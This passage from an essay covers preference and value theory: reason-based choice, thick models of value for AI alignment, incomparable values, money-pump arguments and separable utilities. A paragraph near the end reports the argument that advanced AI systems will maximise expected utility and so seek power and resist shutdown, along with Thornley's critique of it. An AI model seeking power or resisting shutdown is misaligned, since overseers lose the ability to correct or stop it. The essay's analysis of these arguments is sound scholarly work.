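A defender of fixed preferences could argue that the climber learned something, but Dietrich and List reply that such changes don't follow the pattern of learning. Someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability must already have given some chance to whatever she discovers, whereas people sometimes start caring about things that had never occurred to them. Learning also mostly runs one way, by ruling possibilities out, whereas a property can become salient, fade and return. An alcoholic may refuse to enter a bar because he expects the wine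 to tempt him once he is inside, which is hard to explain if only information can change his preferences.

Dietrich and List think a more promising defence of stable preferences is to treat the weighing relation as a preference over options as the person perceives them. Someone who sees a caffè latte and a flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them, and once she notices a difference, the same underlying preference may favour one. By 2014, in the abstract of a talk called *Reason-Based Rationalization*, they were calling this relation a "fundamental preference relation" themselves. *A preference change or a perception change?* (2015) presents two examples to show that the two readings in its title are not always interchangeable, though they can look like descriptions of one theory.

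A fixed weighing relation also limits what the model can explain. The cake eater ranks {sweet} above ∅, and {sweet, healthy} above {healthy}, so there is no state in which she prefers a plain cake to an otherwise identical sweet one. If she starts to find sweet things sickly at fifty, the theorist must either change the weighing relation or add "sickly" to the list of properties. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change the weighing relation.

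### Could any behaviour refute the model?

A theorist can explain any change in someone's choices by claiming that a new property has become salient, just as a defender of fixed tastes can claim a new stock. Dietrich and List raise this objection themselves, but answer that their model makes predictions once a theorist commits to hypotheses about which states are possible, which observable situations lead to which state, and how the person weighs properties.

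Even one such hypothesis can make the model testable. Suppose at most three properties can be salient at once. An option can then have any of 2³ = 8 combinations of them, so nobody's ranking can have more than eight levels. A person who consistently sorted cakes into nine levels would refute the hypothesis. If instead every situation produces the same state, the model reduces to the standard one with a fixed ranking, which people's choices can also refute.

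Dietrich and List's model makes predictions only when combined with a hypothesis about which properties are salient to the person choosing. Those predictions can fail, which answers the charge that nothing could count against the model. But Dietrich and List accept that a theorist whose predictions fail can always drop the hypothesis and keep the model, and they say that scientists in every field face the same choice. How serious this problem is depends on whether anyone can identify the salient properties without looking at the choices they are meant to explain.

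The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, doubts that the theory offers a way to do this. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. A theorist who said that only the cup's colour was salient would predict her choice correctly. Swapping the cups would expose the mistake, unless the theorist then said that the swap had made taste salient. To rule out that reply, a psychologist would need separate evidence of salience, such as what the drinker looks at or mentions before choosing.

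In their 2011 paper, Dietrich and List allow two readings of their axioms. On the first, salience is a psychological fact, and experiments could refute the axioms. On the second, the theorist uses the axioms to identify salient properties, so if a person is not indifferent between two options that are alike in every property on the list, the list must be incomplete. The second reading makes the axioms impossible to refute, so they lose their empirical content. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) extends the theory so that features of the situation can also be salient. This would cover the visitor who stays when his host offers only tea but leaves when the host offers cocaine as well, though it also gives the theorist one more thing to adjust.

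### What a ranking hides

In this model, both "is safe" and "will impress the neighbours" can be salient, and presumably so can an addict's craving. Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons, which explain a preference, from normative reasons, which would justify it. The prospect of cheap oil, for example, may explain a politician's preference for invading an oil-producing country without justifying it. But Dietrich and List leave it to other theories to identify the good reasons.

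In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He wrote that the "purely economic man is indeed close to being a social moron", since someone who had no use for these distinctions could be perfectly consistent and still rather foolish.

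Sen distinguished two motives for a choice, sympathy and commitment. A nurse might stay late with a frightened patient from either one. If she acts from sympathy, his fear upsets her, and staying makes her feel better. If she acts from commitment, she would be happier at home but thinks leaving would be wrong. In both cases she ranks staying above leaving, so the ranking doesn't show which motive she has.

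One remedy is to give the nurse two rankings, one for her interests and one for her moral views. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts Sen's objection that she would then have no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposed that people also rank the rankings. The nurse might rank the preferences of someone more devoted to patients first, her own second, and those of someone wholly selfish last. This shows which preferences she would rather have, but doesn't give her reasons for preferring them.

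In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value things in different ways, not merely to different degrees. They love some things, respect others, and merely use others. One man may refuse to deceive a stranger for €500, and another may refuse to sell his grandmother's ring for the same amount. A preference ranking would show that both turned down €500, but not that the first did so out of respect for a person and the second because he cherished a keepsake.

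### Values as patterns of attention

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to record the reasons behind people's preferences in a form that AI developers could use. They start with the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the quietness criterion counts as a value, because it expresses something she cherishes.

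They then ask people what they pay attention to when they make a choice. From the answers, they keep the considerations that a person sees as part of living well, and define a value as a set of such considerations that people often use together in the same kind of situation. By this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person attends to the strength of the evidence behind her claims, another to how a listener might misunderstand him, and a third to whether her words feel true to her. All three would tick "honesty" on a questionnaire, but they might respond differently to a friend who asks whether his novel is any good.

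Klingefjord and colleagues use a chatbot to interview people about their values. If someone offers a slogan such as "Abortion is Murder", the chatbot asks about choices the person has made and what mattered in them, then writes the answer on a "values card". The researchers link these cards into a "moral graph" to combine many people's values. They tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, and 89.1% of the participants felt well represented. This suggests that people recognise themselves in the cards, but it doesn't show how an AI system trained on the cards would behave, because the researchers left the training for later work.

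### The case for thick models

*Full-Stack Alignment*, which Edelman and many co-authors wrote, turns this approach into a wider programme. It calls for thick models of value, structured representations that record why something matters and not only how it ranks. It sets out three requirements for them:

- They should distinguish values from other signals, such as fads and addictions, so that nobody mistakes compulsive scrolling for a desire for connection.
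- They should represent shared norms and collective goods, such as trust within a community, as well as individual wants.
- They should carry over to new situations, so that people can trace a decision in an unfamiliar case to values they have already endorsed.

Preference orderings do badly on the first requirement, because anything that affects choice can affect them. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices that people make under the influence of addiction or without full information. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that a preference ordering can't determine which influences to exclude or how much information counts as full, so economists must make those judgements on other grounds.

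The paper also argues against what it calls "values-as-text", the practice of writing principles in ordinary language and relying on a language model to interpret them. If developers instruct a system to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, it could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without solving the problems. Each response is helpful in some sense, and the instruction doesn't specify which one the developers meant. Written principles can also include political slogans, or suggestions from the AI system that the user merely accepted.

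This second argument is weaker than the first, because the alternative also relies on text. One honesty card lists "details that paint a full picture", which a language model also has to interpret. The cards are more specific and record the situations they apply to, which should reduce the variation in how models interpret them, but experiments are needed to test whether the reduction is large enough to matter.

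In a table comparing the three approaches, *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations and a need for collaboration across disciplines. The table also lists hoped-for outcomes of thick models, such as an assistant that realises its user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The comparison is uneven because it sets these hopes against the worst results of the other approaches, such as endless scrolling on social media.

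### Who decides what counts as a value?

*Full-Stack Alignment* describes four ways to separate values and norms from everything else that affects choice. A designer can restrict the content of values and norms, for example to criteria that are part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth. She can require a link to real practices, such as a community's acceptance of a norm. She can ask whether a consideration proves good from many standpoints, as honesty tends to. Or she can admit a new value only if it improves on an older one, perhaps by correcting an oversight.

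These tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a man spends most evenings playing online poker. He may sincerely say that reading opponents well is part of a good life, and he belongs to a community of players with its own norms. His family may see the habit as a disaster. According to the paper, many theories use all four approaches at once, which leaves open whose judgment should count when they conflict.

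The paper compares its proposal to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences without dictating what people say. In practice the form can affect the content. The paper reports that people who wanted the chatbot to tell a pregnant Christian girl "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came, on reflection, to attend to things like her opportunities to consult trusted mentors. Many supporters of abortion rights could accept that consideration. But a believer might object that the interview has replaced his value of obedience to scripture with something milder. In the interview's defence, Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards.

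The objection that repaired preferences depend on outside judgements about what is good for people also applies to thick models. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that every method of learning what people value embeds such judgements, if only in the choice of questions, and that designers should therefore state them openly. Stating them helps because people can dispute a published test of what counts as an addiction more easily than one hidden in a data-cleaning rule, but publishing the test doesn't make it neutral.

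### A utility function over richer descriptions

A defender of utility functions might accept all this and reply that the reasons belong in the descriptions of the options, as in the case of the two patients and their doctors. This works for Dietrich and List's model, since they show that the weighing relation can be read as a stable preference over perceived options. Schwarz regards their theory as essentially a rebranding of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method that assigns utility to combinations of properties, with the added idea that the relevant properties vary between situations.

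*Full-Stack Alignment* partly concedes the point when it says that utility functions cannot encode justifications "without impractically large state spaces". Twenty yes-or-no properties make 1,048,576 combinations, but a theorist can often reduce the number by assuming some structure. In the 2011 paper, Dietrich and List show that, under slightly different axioms and with at least three dimensions that make a difference, a person's utility is a sum of separate values, one for each salient dimension. With ten dimensions, a theorist then needs ten functions of one variable instead of as many as 1,024 functions of up to ten variables each. However, this simpler form cannot represent cases where one dimension alters the worth of another.

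Some justifications fit easily into a utility function. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of someone who values honesty because it enables trust, and says that preferences cannot easily represent this. But a utility function over both honesty and trust could assign no extra value to honesty when the level of trust is the same, which would distinguish this person from someone who values honesty for its own sake.

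No utility function can show whether a change from one function to another was an improvement. A society that once accepted slavery and now rejects it has had two preference rankings, and both could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Anyone who calls the change progress has to point to something besides the rankings, such as a mistake in the reasons people gave for accepting slavery.

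## Plural values that may not be comparable

Most of the models so far assume that a person's ranking is complete. Even if the ranking changes or derives from her reasons, at any one moment she could say of any two options that one is better or that they are equally good. Some value pluralists disagree. They think there are several basic values that do not reduce to one, and that two options serving different values may have no ranking, even as equals.

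### One basic value or several

Monists and pluralists agree that many kinds of things are good, but disagree about what makes them good. A monist might value knowledge and friendship only for the pleasure they give, while a pluralist holds that each is worth having in its own right. Isaiah Berlin, whose political writings made pluralism influential, claimed that liberty and equality conflict at the most fundamental level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that people sometimes have no reasoned way to choose between such goods. A city that assigns pupils to schools by lottery may increase equality but reduce parents' freedom to choose. A pluralist can say that the lottery is the right policy and that parents have still lost something the added equality doesn't replace.

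Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker took this kind of regret as evidence for pluralism. If two options differed only in the amount of one good, someone who chose the larger amount would have nothing to regret. Thomas Hurka replied on the monist's behalf with the example of a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. Giving the ten units is better, but one can reasonably regret that the first person got nothing. Stocker and Williams could reply that they meant regret over a moral loss, and that a monist who counts only total pleasure can't find such a loss in Hurka's example. Still, the example shows that regret alone doesn't prove there are several values.

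Monists can also explain why no quantity of a trivial pleasure seems to outweigh a great one. Suppose the first doughnut adds 1 unit of value and each further doughnut adds half as much as the one before. The total never reaches 2, so a symphony worth 3 is better than any number of doughnuts, even though both are worth something on the same scale. James Griffin objected that a well-informed person might rank some amount of one thing above any amount of another even if the second never became less enjoyable.

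### Does choosing require a common measure?

The monist's best reply starts from the fact that people often choose sensibly between different values. A voter may accept slightly slower trials for better protection of the innocent, but not trials that take ten years. She seems to be using an exchange rate between speed and protection. If she is, the monist argues, both must contain measurable amounts of something, and that is the one basic value. A pluralist who denies this appears committed to saying that she chooses at random.

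Williams called the assumption behind this reply "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". He pointed out that people weigh the beauty of a building against its cost without treating beauty as a kind of money or both as examples of some third thing. On Griffin's account, we can do this by ranking items by what they are worth to a life, and any quantities come from the ranking. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports him on this point because it constructs a numerical scale from preferences without assuming that the options share any ingredient. The voter's exchange rate may therefore result from her comparisons and need not have guided them.

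Stocker and the philosopher Ruth Chang say that people compare unlike goods in terms of something more inclusive. Someone deciding between an afternoon on the beach and an afternoon discussing philosophy can ask which would make the day better spent. A monist may suspect that "a day better spent" is the single basic value under another name. Chang answers that such a covering value has the other values as parts, but she then has to explain what determines how much each part counts.

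The monist can fall back on the weaker claim that anyone who can rank all her options in an orderly way has a common scale, whether or not she has a common value. This is correct under the theorem's conditions. The dispute is then about whether people can always rank their options this way.

### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose the law job pays €60,000 a year and the orchestra €40,000. After long thought, she finds neither career better than the other. One might conclude that they are equally good, but an argument that Chang named the small-improvement argument is meant to rule this out:

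1. The law job at €60,000 is neither better nor worse than the orchestra.
2. The same law job at €62,000 is better than the law job at €60,000.
3. The law job at €62,000 is not better than the orchestra.
4. If the law job at €60,000 and the orchestra were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the law job at €62,000 would be better than the orchestra.
5. Therefore the law job at €60,000 and the orchestra are not equally good.

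If the first and last lines are both true, neither option is better and the two are not equally good, so they are incomparable in the sense introduced earlier. The argument predates Raz's 1986 version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa.

The argument depends on the third step, which is plausible for a raise of €2,000 but much less so for one of €200,000. It therefore doesn't imply that money could never decide the choice between the careers. Someone could also resist the fourth step by comparing the careers to the cups of coffee that each have one more grain of sugar, where indifference isn't transitive. But the coffee drinker can't taste the extra grain, whereas the clarinettist knows exactly how large the raise is.

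### What explains the judgement?

Raz accepted the judgement that neither career is better and that they are not equal, and he thought there was nothing more to say about their relative merits. In his view, reason makes both careers eligible, and the person simply chooses one. He also thought that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month will typically be indignant, and Raz held that believing companionship and money can't be compared is part of being capable of companionship. He didn't mean that companionship is worth more than money, because that would imply that a person who took the money was acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

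Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but she thinks they can still be compared. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good, and reserves the word "incomparable" for items that stand in none of these relations. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. If one small difference of a single kind can't turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, he is also comparable with every earlier sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

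This "chaining argument" resembles the reasoning that one grain never makes the difference between a heap and no heap. In both cases, small steps may add up to a change that no single step appears to cause. In *Parity and Comparability*, Andersson (2016) argues that the principle about small differences may also assume what Chang needs to prove. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity without a chain. On his account, two items are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either, while one is better if rationality requires everyone to prefer it. Two equally reasonable people could therefore choose different careers without either being mistaken about the careers' value.

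John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not help. Likewise, "better than" may have borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that the law job is better. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose the law salary rises gradually until law is clearly better than the orchestra. If the two careers were incomparable just before that, there should be a borderline zone in which it is false that the orchestra is better but not false that law is better. But by the principle, law would then be better throughout that zone, so the zone would not be borderline. Broome therefore rejects incomparability. Several philosophers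 have published counterexamples to the principle, and without it this argument fails.

The simplest explanation is that one career is better and this person doesn't know which. Suppose the orchestra would be worth 60 to her on some scale, and she knows only that the law job would be worth between 50 and 70. A raise worth 1 moves that range to between 51 and 71. She still can't tell which career is better, so we would expect her to hesitate even with the raise.

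The small-improvement argument doesn't establish which of these explanations is right. As Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008), it doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, and the example of the unknown law job shows that ignorance can produce the same hesitation. Ignorance is a plausible explanation for a student who has tried neither career, but less so for someone who has spent ten years in each and still hesitates, unless there is an exact salary at which law becomes better and no amount of experience would reveal it. Everyone already needs vagueness to explain words like "bald". Defenders of parity or incomparability are proposing something new about value, so they need to show that vagueness can't account for the same cases.

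The explanations also suggest different advice. A person who doesn't know which option is better should find out more if she can. Chang thinks that a choice between truly incomparable options can't be objectively rational, and that parity avoids this problem. But Amartya Sen's rule requires only that a person choose something no worse than the alternatives, so she may take either career if the two are incomparable or on a par. If she is merely ignorant, one career may well be worse, and the rule excludes it even though she can't tell which it is.

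### A set of utility functions

Decision theorists can describe such a person without settling why she hesitates. Rabinowicz observes that vectors of numbers might capture how two items compare even when no single number does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had the same idea in 1944, writing of "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop it.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which a journal published in 2004, proved the corresponding theorem. They drop completeness and keep transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. Provided the set of outcomes is compact, as any finite list is, a preference relation meets these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

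p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

One lottery is at least as good as another only if all the functions rank it at least as high. If the functions rank the two differently, the person has a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. The example of the lawyer and the clarinettist needs only two functions: u₁, which gives more weight to artistic satisfaction, and u₂, which gives more weight to security.

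| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law at €60,000 | 6 | 7 |
| Law at €62,000 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Orchestra at €40,000 | 8 | 4 |
| Orchestra at €42,000 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Law at €60,000 with a four-day week | 9 | 9 |

Both functions rank law at €62,000 above law at €60,000, so she prefers the raise. But one function ranks the orchestra above both of these law jobs and the other ranks it below both, so the raise doesn't settle the choice between careers. Both rank the four-day law job above the orchestra, so a large enough improvement does settle it. If the two careers had been equal, each function would have given them the same number, and any raise would have settled the choice.

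Numbers in different columns can't be compared in size, because each function still has an arbitrary zero and unit. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets of functions represent the same preferences exactly when one can build the functions in each set from those in the other by multiplying them by positive numbers, adding them together, adding constants and taking limits. Adding mixtures of u₁ and u₂ to the set therefore doesn't change the preferences it represents, because whenever both functions rank two options the same way, every mixture does too.

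Adding the columns gives a single function again, of the kind Robert Aumann studied in 1962. The sum respects every preference the person has, but it also ranks two careers that she doesn't, giving law at €60,000 a total of 13 and the orchestra 12. Counting u₁ twice reverses the order, with 19 for law and 20 for the orchestra. Neither set of totals shows which pairs of careers she leaves unranked.

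The theorem also bears on a puzzle about risk that Caspar Hare published in 2010. She must choose between two plans, and a coin toss will then decide her career and salary. Under plan X she gets law at €62,000 on heads and the orchestra at €42,000 on tails. Under plan Y she gets the orchestra at €40,000 on heads and law at €60,000 on tails. Each career pays €2,000 more under X than under Y. Yet however the coin lands, the job she gets under X is not better than the one she would have got under Y. Hare thinks she should choose X, but philosophers still disagree.

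X has the higher expected utility under both functions, with 7.5 against Y's 7 under u₁ and 6 against Y's 5.5 under u₂. X ranks higher because the theorem describes a lottery only by its prizes and their chances, and ignores which side of the coin brings which prize. Someone who denies that X is better has to explain why the pairing of sides with prizes matters.

The set of functions is compatible with several explanations of her hesitation. Someone who attributes it to vagueness can treat each function as one way of making "better" precise, someone who attributes it to ignorance can treat each as a guess about the true values, and Rabinowicz can treat each as a permissible set of preferences. For Chang this is a limitation, because parity and complete incomparability both appear only as disagreement between functions.

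### A money pump against gaps

If preferential gaps are rational, they should not lead people to give up money for nothing. In 1997, Chang described a sequence of offers that seems to show they can. The lawyer-clarinettist holds the law offer at €60,000. A recruiter lets her exchange it for the orchestra, and then exchange the orchestra for a law job at €58,000. She has no preference against either exchange, so she might make both. She would then have a worse version of the job she started with, even though she knew about both exchanges in advance.

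This differs from the dean's scheme against cyclic preferences, because nothing compels her to accept. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes a policy that removes even the risk: never choose an option that is strictly worse, by one's own preferences, than one already turned down. Since she gave up law at €60,000, she refuses law at €58,000 and stays in the orchestra. Refusing doesn't leave her worse off by her own preferences, because she didn't prefer the €58,000 job to the orchestra.

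Thornley also argues that the policy never makes a person act against her preferences, if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee her later choices. Suppose she turned down option A, and the policy then ruled out B because it is worse than A, leaving only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept A.

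In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson agrees that the recruiter's two offers don't force a loss. A careful person would decline the first exchange, because it might lead to something worse than law at €60,000 and can't lead to anything better. But he turns this caution against her with a longer sequence. She again holds law at €60,000, and the recruiter makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

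- First, law at €58,000.
- If she declines, law at €56,000.
- If she declines again, the orchestra at €40,000.
- If she declines that too, the orchestra at €38,000, with her original job as the alternative.

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer, where the employee might choose either her original job or the orchestra at €38,000. At the third offer, she therefore takes the orchestra at €40,000 out of caution, since declining might leave her with the lower-paid orchestra post and couldn't get her anything she prefers. So at the second offer she is choosing between law at €56,000 and the orchestra at €40,000, and might take either. At the first offer, declining could leave her with law at €56,000 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to law at €58,000. She accepts €58,000, although she could have kept €60,000 by refusing every offer.

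Thornley's policy also protects her here. If she reached the last offer, she would already have turned down the orchestra at €40,000, so she would refuse it at €38,000 and keep her original job. If she reached the second offer, she would already have turned down law at €58,000, so she would refuse €56,000. Declining the first offer can then lead only to law at €60,000 or the orchestra at €40,000. Neither is worse than law at €58,000, so the same caution that trapped her before now leads her to decline.

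### Should past offers count?

Gustafsson anticipated this kind of defence in a book published before Thornley's post. He assumes that only the options still available should guide a choice. Once the original law job is gone, he argues, the fact that she could have kept it is a sunk cost, like the price of a cinema ticket for a film she no longer wants to see. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to stick to a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning such a plan, because by then she has no preference between her remaining options.

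This reply works better against a claim about what rationality requires than against a claim about what people or machines will do. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences. Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have such preferences, and for that question it matters only that a system could follow the policy, whether or not breaking it would be irrational.

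The comparison with sunk costs is also weaker than it looks. Someone who sits through a dull film because she paid for the ticket would prefer to leave, but lets the past override that preference. The clarinettist who refuses law at €58,000 has no preference that the past could override, and she needs some way to decide. The money pumps therefore give a person with gaps in her preferences a good reason to remember what she has turned down, but not a comparably good reason to close the gaps.

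One drawback of the policy is that two clarinettists with identical preferences and offers may have to act differently because one of them once turned down a better-paid law job. A person with complete preferences can ignore such history. The policy can also become too strict when values change. If a clarinettist comes to dislike performing after five years in the orchestra, she may reasonably take a law job at €58,000 even though she once refused one at €60,000. She now prefers law to the orchestra, so refusing would mean acting against her preferences, which Thornley's proof was supposed to rule out. His proof assumes that she can foresee her later choices, and she did not foresee this one. Broome's view handles the case better. He thinks that someone may go back on an earlier choice if she repudiates it, and that she is in a puzzling position only if she endorses both choices at once.

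Gustafsson answers another common objection to completeness, that nobody could rank every pair of options. He counts a person as having a preference between two options if she would rank them after comparing them, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. This answer covers pairs she has never considered, but it doesn't help with the lawyer and the clarinettist, because she has already compared them at length.

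The dispute matters to AI safety because researchers in the field have often cited "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow strategies that are worse by its own standards. Many then infer that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, and so are likely to seek power and resist shutdown. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about exploitation, and that money-pump arguments depend on assumptions an agent may not satisfy. It adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all presuppose completeness, so they don't apply to an agent that leaves some options unranked. But his argument against cycles doesn't presuppose completeness, so someone who leaves law and music unranked can still be exploited if she prefers law to medicine, medicine to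 teaching and teaching to law.

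## Values whose worth depends on other values

A person whose ranking is complete may still be unable to say what each of her values is worth by itself. She might admire success in an honest colleague but find it slightly repellent in a dishonest one. No fixed score for success would then be right, because its worth depends on whether honesty comes with it. This kind of interdependence is a failure of separability. Whether a change in one value brings changes in others is a different question, which psychologists study with Schwartz's value circle.

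### Moore's organic unities

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts. He thought that being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable, whereas the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Consciousness alone doesn't explain the difference, because he thought being conscious of a dull object often has hardly any value either. So adding the value of the object to the value of consciousness doesn't give the value of the whole. Moore called such wholes "organic".

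The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) expresses the value of a whole as a sum. If the parts have values a and b by themselves, the whole is worth a + b + c, where c comes from their combination. Moore insisted that the parts keep their own values, because he held that a thing's intrinsic value can't depend on its relations to other things. Someone who rejects that assumption can say instead that the first part's value changes from a to a + c, which gives the same total.

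The two versions differ in a case like punishment. Moore thought that vice and pain are both bad, but that a situation where a vicious person suffers punishment is better than one where they escape it. Suppose the vice counts −10, the pain −4 and the fit between them +6. Punished vice is then worth −8 and unpunished vice −10. On Moore's version the pain is still bad, so a judge can be glad of the sentence and sorry about the suffering. On the other version the pain is worth +2 in this situation, so the judge should only be pleased by it. Most people would find the first attitude more decent, which is some evidence for Moore's version in this case.

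### Reasons that change direction

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds a similar view about reasons, called holism. On this view, a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Humour is often a reason to make a remark, but perhaps only if the audience will appreciate it, and it may be a stronger reason when the mood is too gloomy. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all to make it, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs.

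Some critics answer that Dancy describes the reasons too briefly. If the full reason for making a remark is that it is funny, harmless and welcome to this audience, that reason may always count in favour of making it. But the longer the description, the less often the same reason recurs, and the harder it is to believe that people act on it.

Dancy uses holism to argue that morality doesn't consist of principles. Other critics accept holism but reject that conclusion, since a principle can include the conditions under which a consideration counts. For example, Kant, who based his ethics on principles, arguably thought that someone's happiness favours an act only when the moral law permits it.

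### When a sum of scores can represent preferences

Economists have worked out when each value can be scored separately. The main condition is preferential independence. A group of values is preferentially independent if a person's preferences among different levels of those values stay the same whatever levels the other values are held at. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives an example in which the condition fails. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle if she has none.

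Gerard Debreu published the central theorem in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose that at least three values matter to a person, that their levels vary continuously, and that a continuous utility function represents her preferences. Then there are functions v₁, …, vₙ, one for each value, such that

x ≽ y exactly when v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ)

if and only if every group of her values is preferentially independent of the rest. A weighted sum has this form, with each vᵢ equal to a weight multiplied by a score.

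Ten values form 1,022 groups that include at least one value but not all ten, so checking whether each group is independent of the rest would be tedious. According to *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976), W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that if two overlapping groups are each independent of the rest, then so are their union, their intersection, and the parts that only one of them contains. If a researcher finds that nine overlapping pairs (the first and second values, the second and third, and so on) are each independent, all the other groups must be too.

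With only two values, preferential independence isn't enough. Bergstrom considers the utility function x + y + xy². Someone with this function always wants more of both values, so neither ever reverses the other. She is indifferent between (1, 1) and (3, 0), which both come to 3, and between (3, 2) and (8, 1), which both come to 17. If a sum v(x) + w(y) fitted her preferences, then

v(1) + w(1) = v(3) + w(0) and v(3) + w(2) = v(8) + w(1).

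Adding these equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves v(1) + w(2) = v(8) + w(0). She would then have to be indifferent between (1, 2) and (8, 0), but their utilities are 7 and 8. Debreu showed that preferences over two values can be represented as a sum only if this kind of cancelling, called double cancellation, never leads to a contradiction.

Bergstrom also assumes that any level of one value can occur with any level of the others. This assumption is natural for apples and pears, but less so for values such as honesty and trust. John Broome's chapter *The Separability Theorems* (2017) warns that the published proofs rely on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts.

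### Honest and dishonest success

Suppose someone assigns these utilities to four ways a colleague's project might turn out:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 4 |
| Dishonest | 0 | 1 |

She prefers success to failure if the colleague is honest, but failure to success if he is dishonest, perhaps because she doesn't want cheating to be rewarded. Adding separate scores for honesty and success can't represent these preferences, because success would have to score higher than failure when he is honest and lower when he is dishonest. Changing the numbers wouldn't help as long as the outcomes stayed in the same order.

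A formula with one more term does fit. Let h be 1 if the colleague is honest and 0 if not, and let s be 1 if he succeeds and 0 if not. Then

u = 1 + 3h − s + 7hs.

The last term is an interaction term, and its coefficient of 7 corresponds to Moore's c. The term represents the fact that honesty changes the worth of success, but not the reason. Thick models are meant to add that kind of information.

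The formula seems to imply that success by itself is slightly bad. But this is only because it takes dishonest failure as its starting point. If we start from honest failure and let d be 1 for dishonesty, we get

u = 4 + 6s − 3d − 7ds.

Now success is good and dishonesty spoils it. Both formulas produce the same four utilities, so we couldn't learn from the person's choices, even among lotteries, which one describes the real worth of success. Moore's separate test was to imagine a universe containing only the thing in question and ask whether it would be good. The test is hard to apply to success, because anyone who succeeds does so either honestly or dishonestly.

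A defender of weighted sums can count honest success as an additional value. If she gives 3 points for honesty, −1 for success and 7 for honest success, a sum fits again. This resembles the reply to Dancy that builds the context into the reason. This approach always works, but she now has to score a combination of values as well as the values she began with.

### What interactions cost

Values can also interact without reversing each other. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made a simple form for such cases standard in decision analysis. For two values, with the worst level of each at zero, it is

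u(x, y) = u(x) + u(y) + k·u(x)·u(y).

Suppose friendship without leisure is worth 2, leisure without friendship is worth 3, and both together are worth 8. The combined worth exceeds the sum of the separate worths by 3. Dividing this difference by the product of the separate worths, 6, gives k = 1/2, which means each value makes the other more worthwhile. If both together were worth only 4, k would be −1/6, and each would partly replace the other.

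Keeney derives the form from utility independence, which extends preferential independence to lotteries. Utility independence requires that a person's preferences among lotteries over one value not depend on the levels of the others. The other values can then scale the worth of friendship up or down but never make it negative. The honesty example violates this condition, so it needs the more general formula, which has a separate coefficient for each term.

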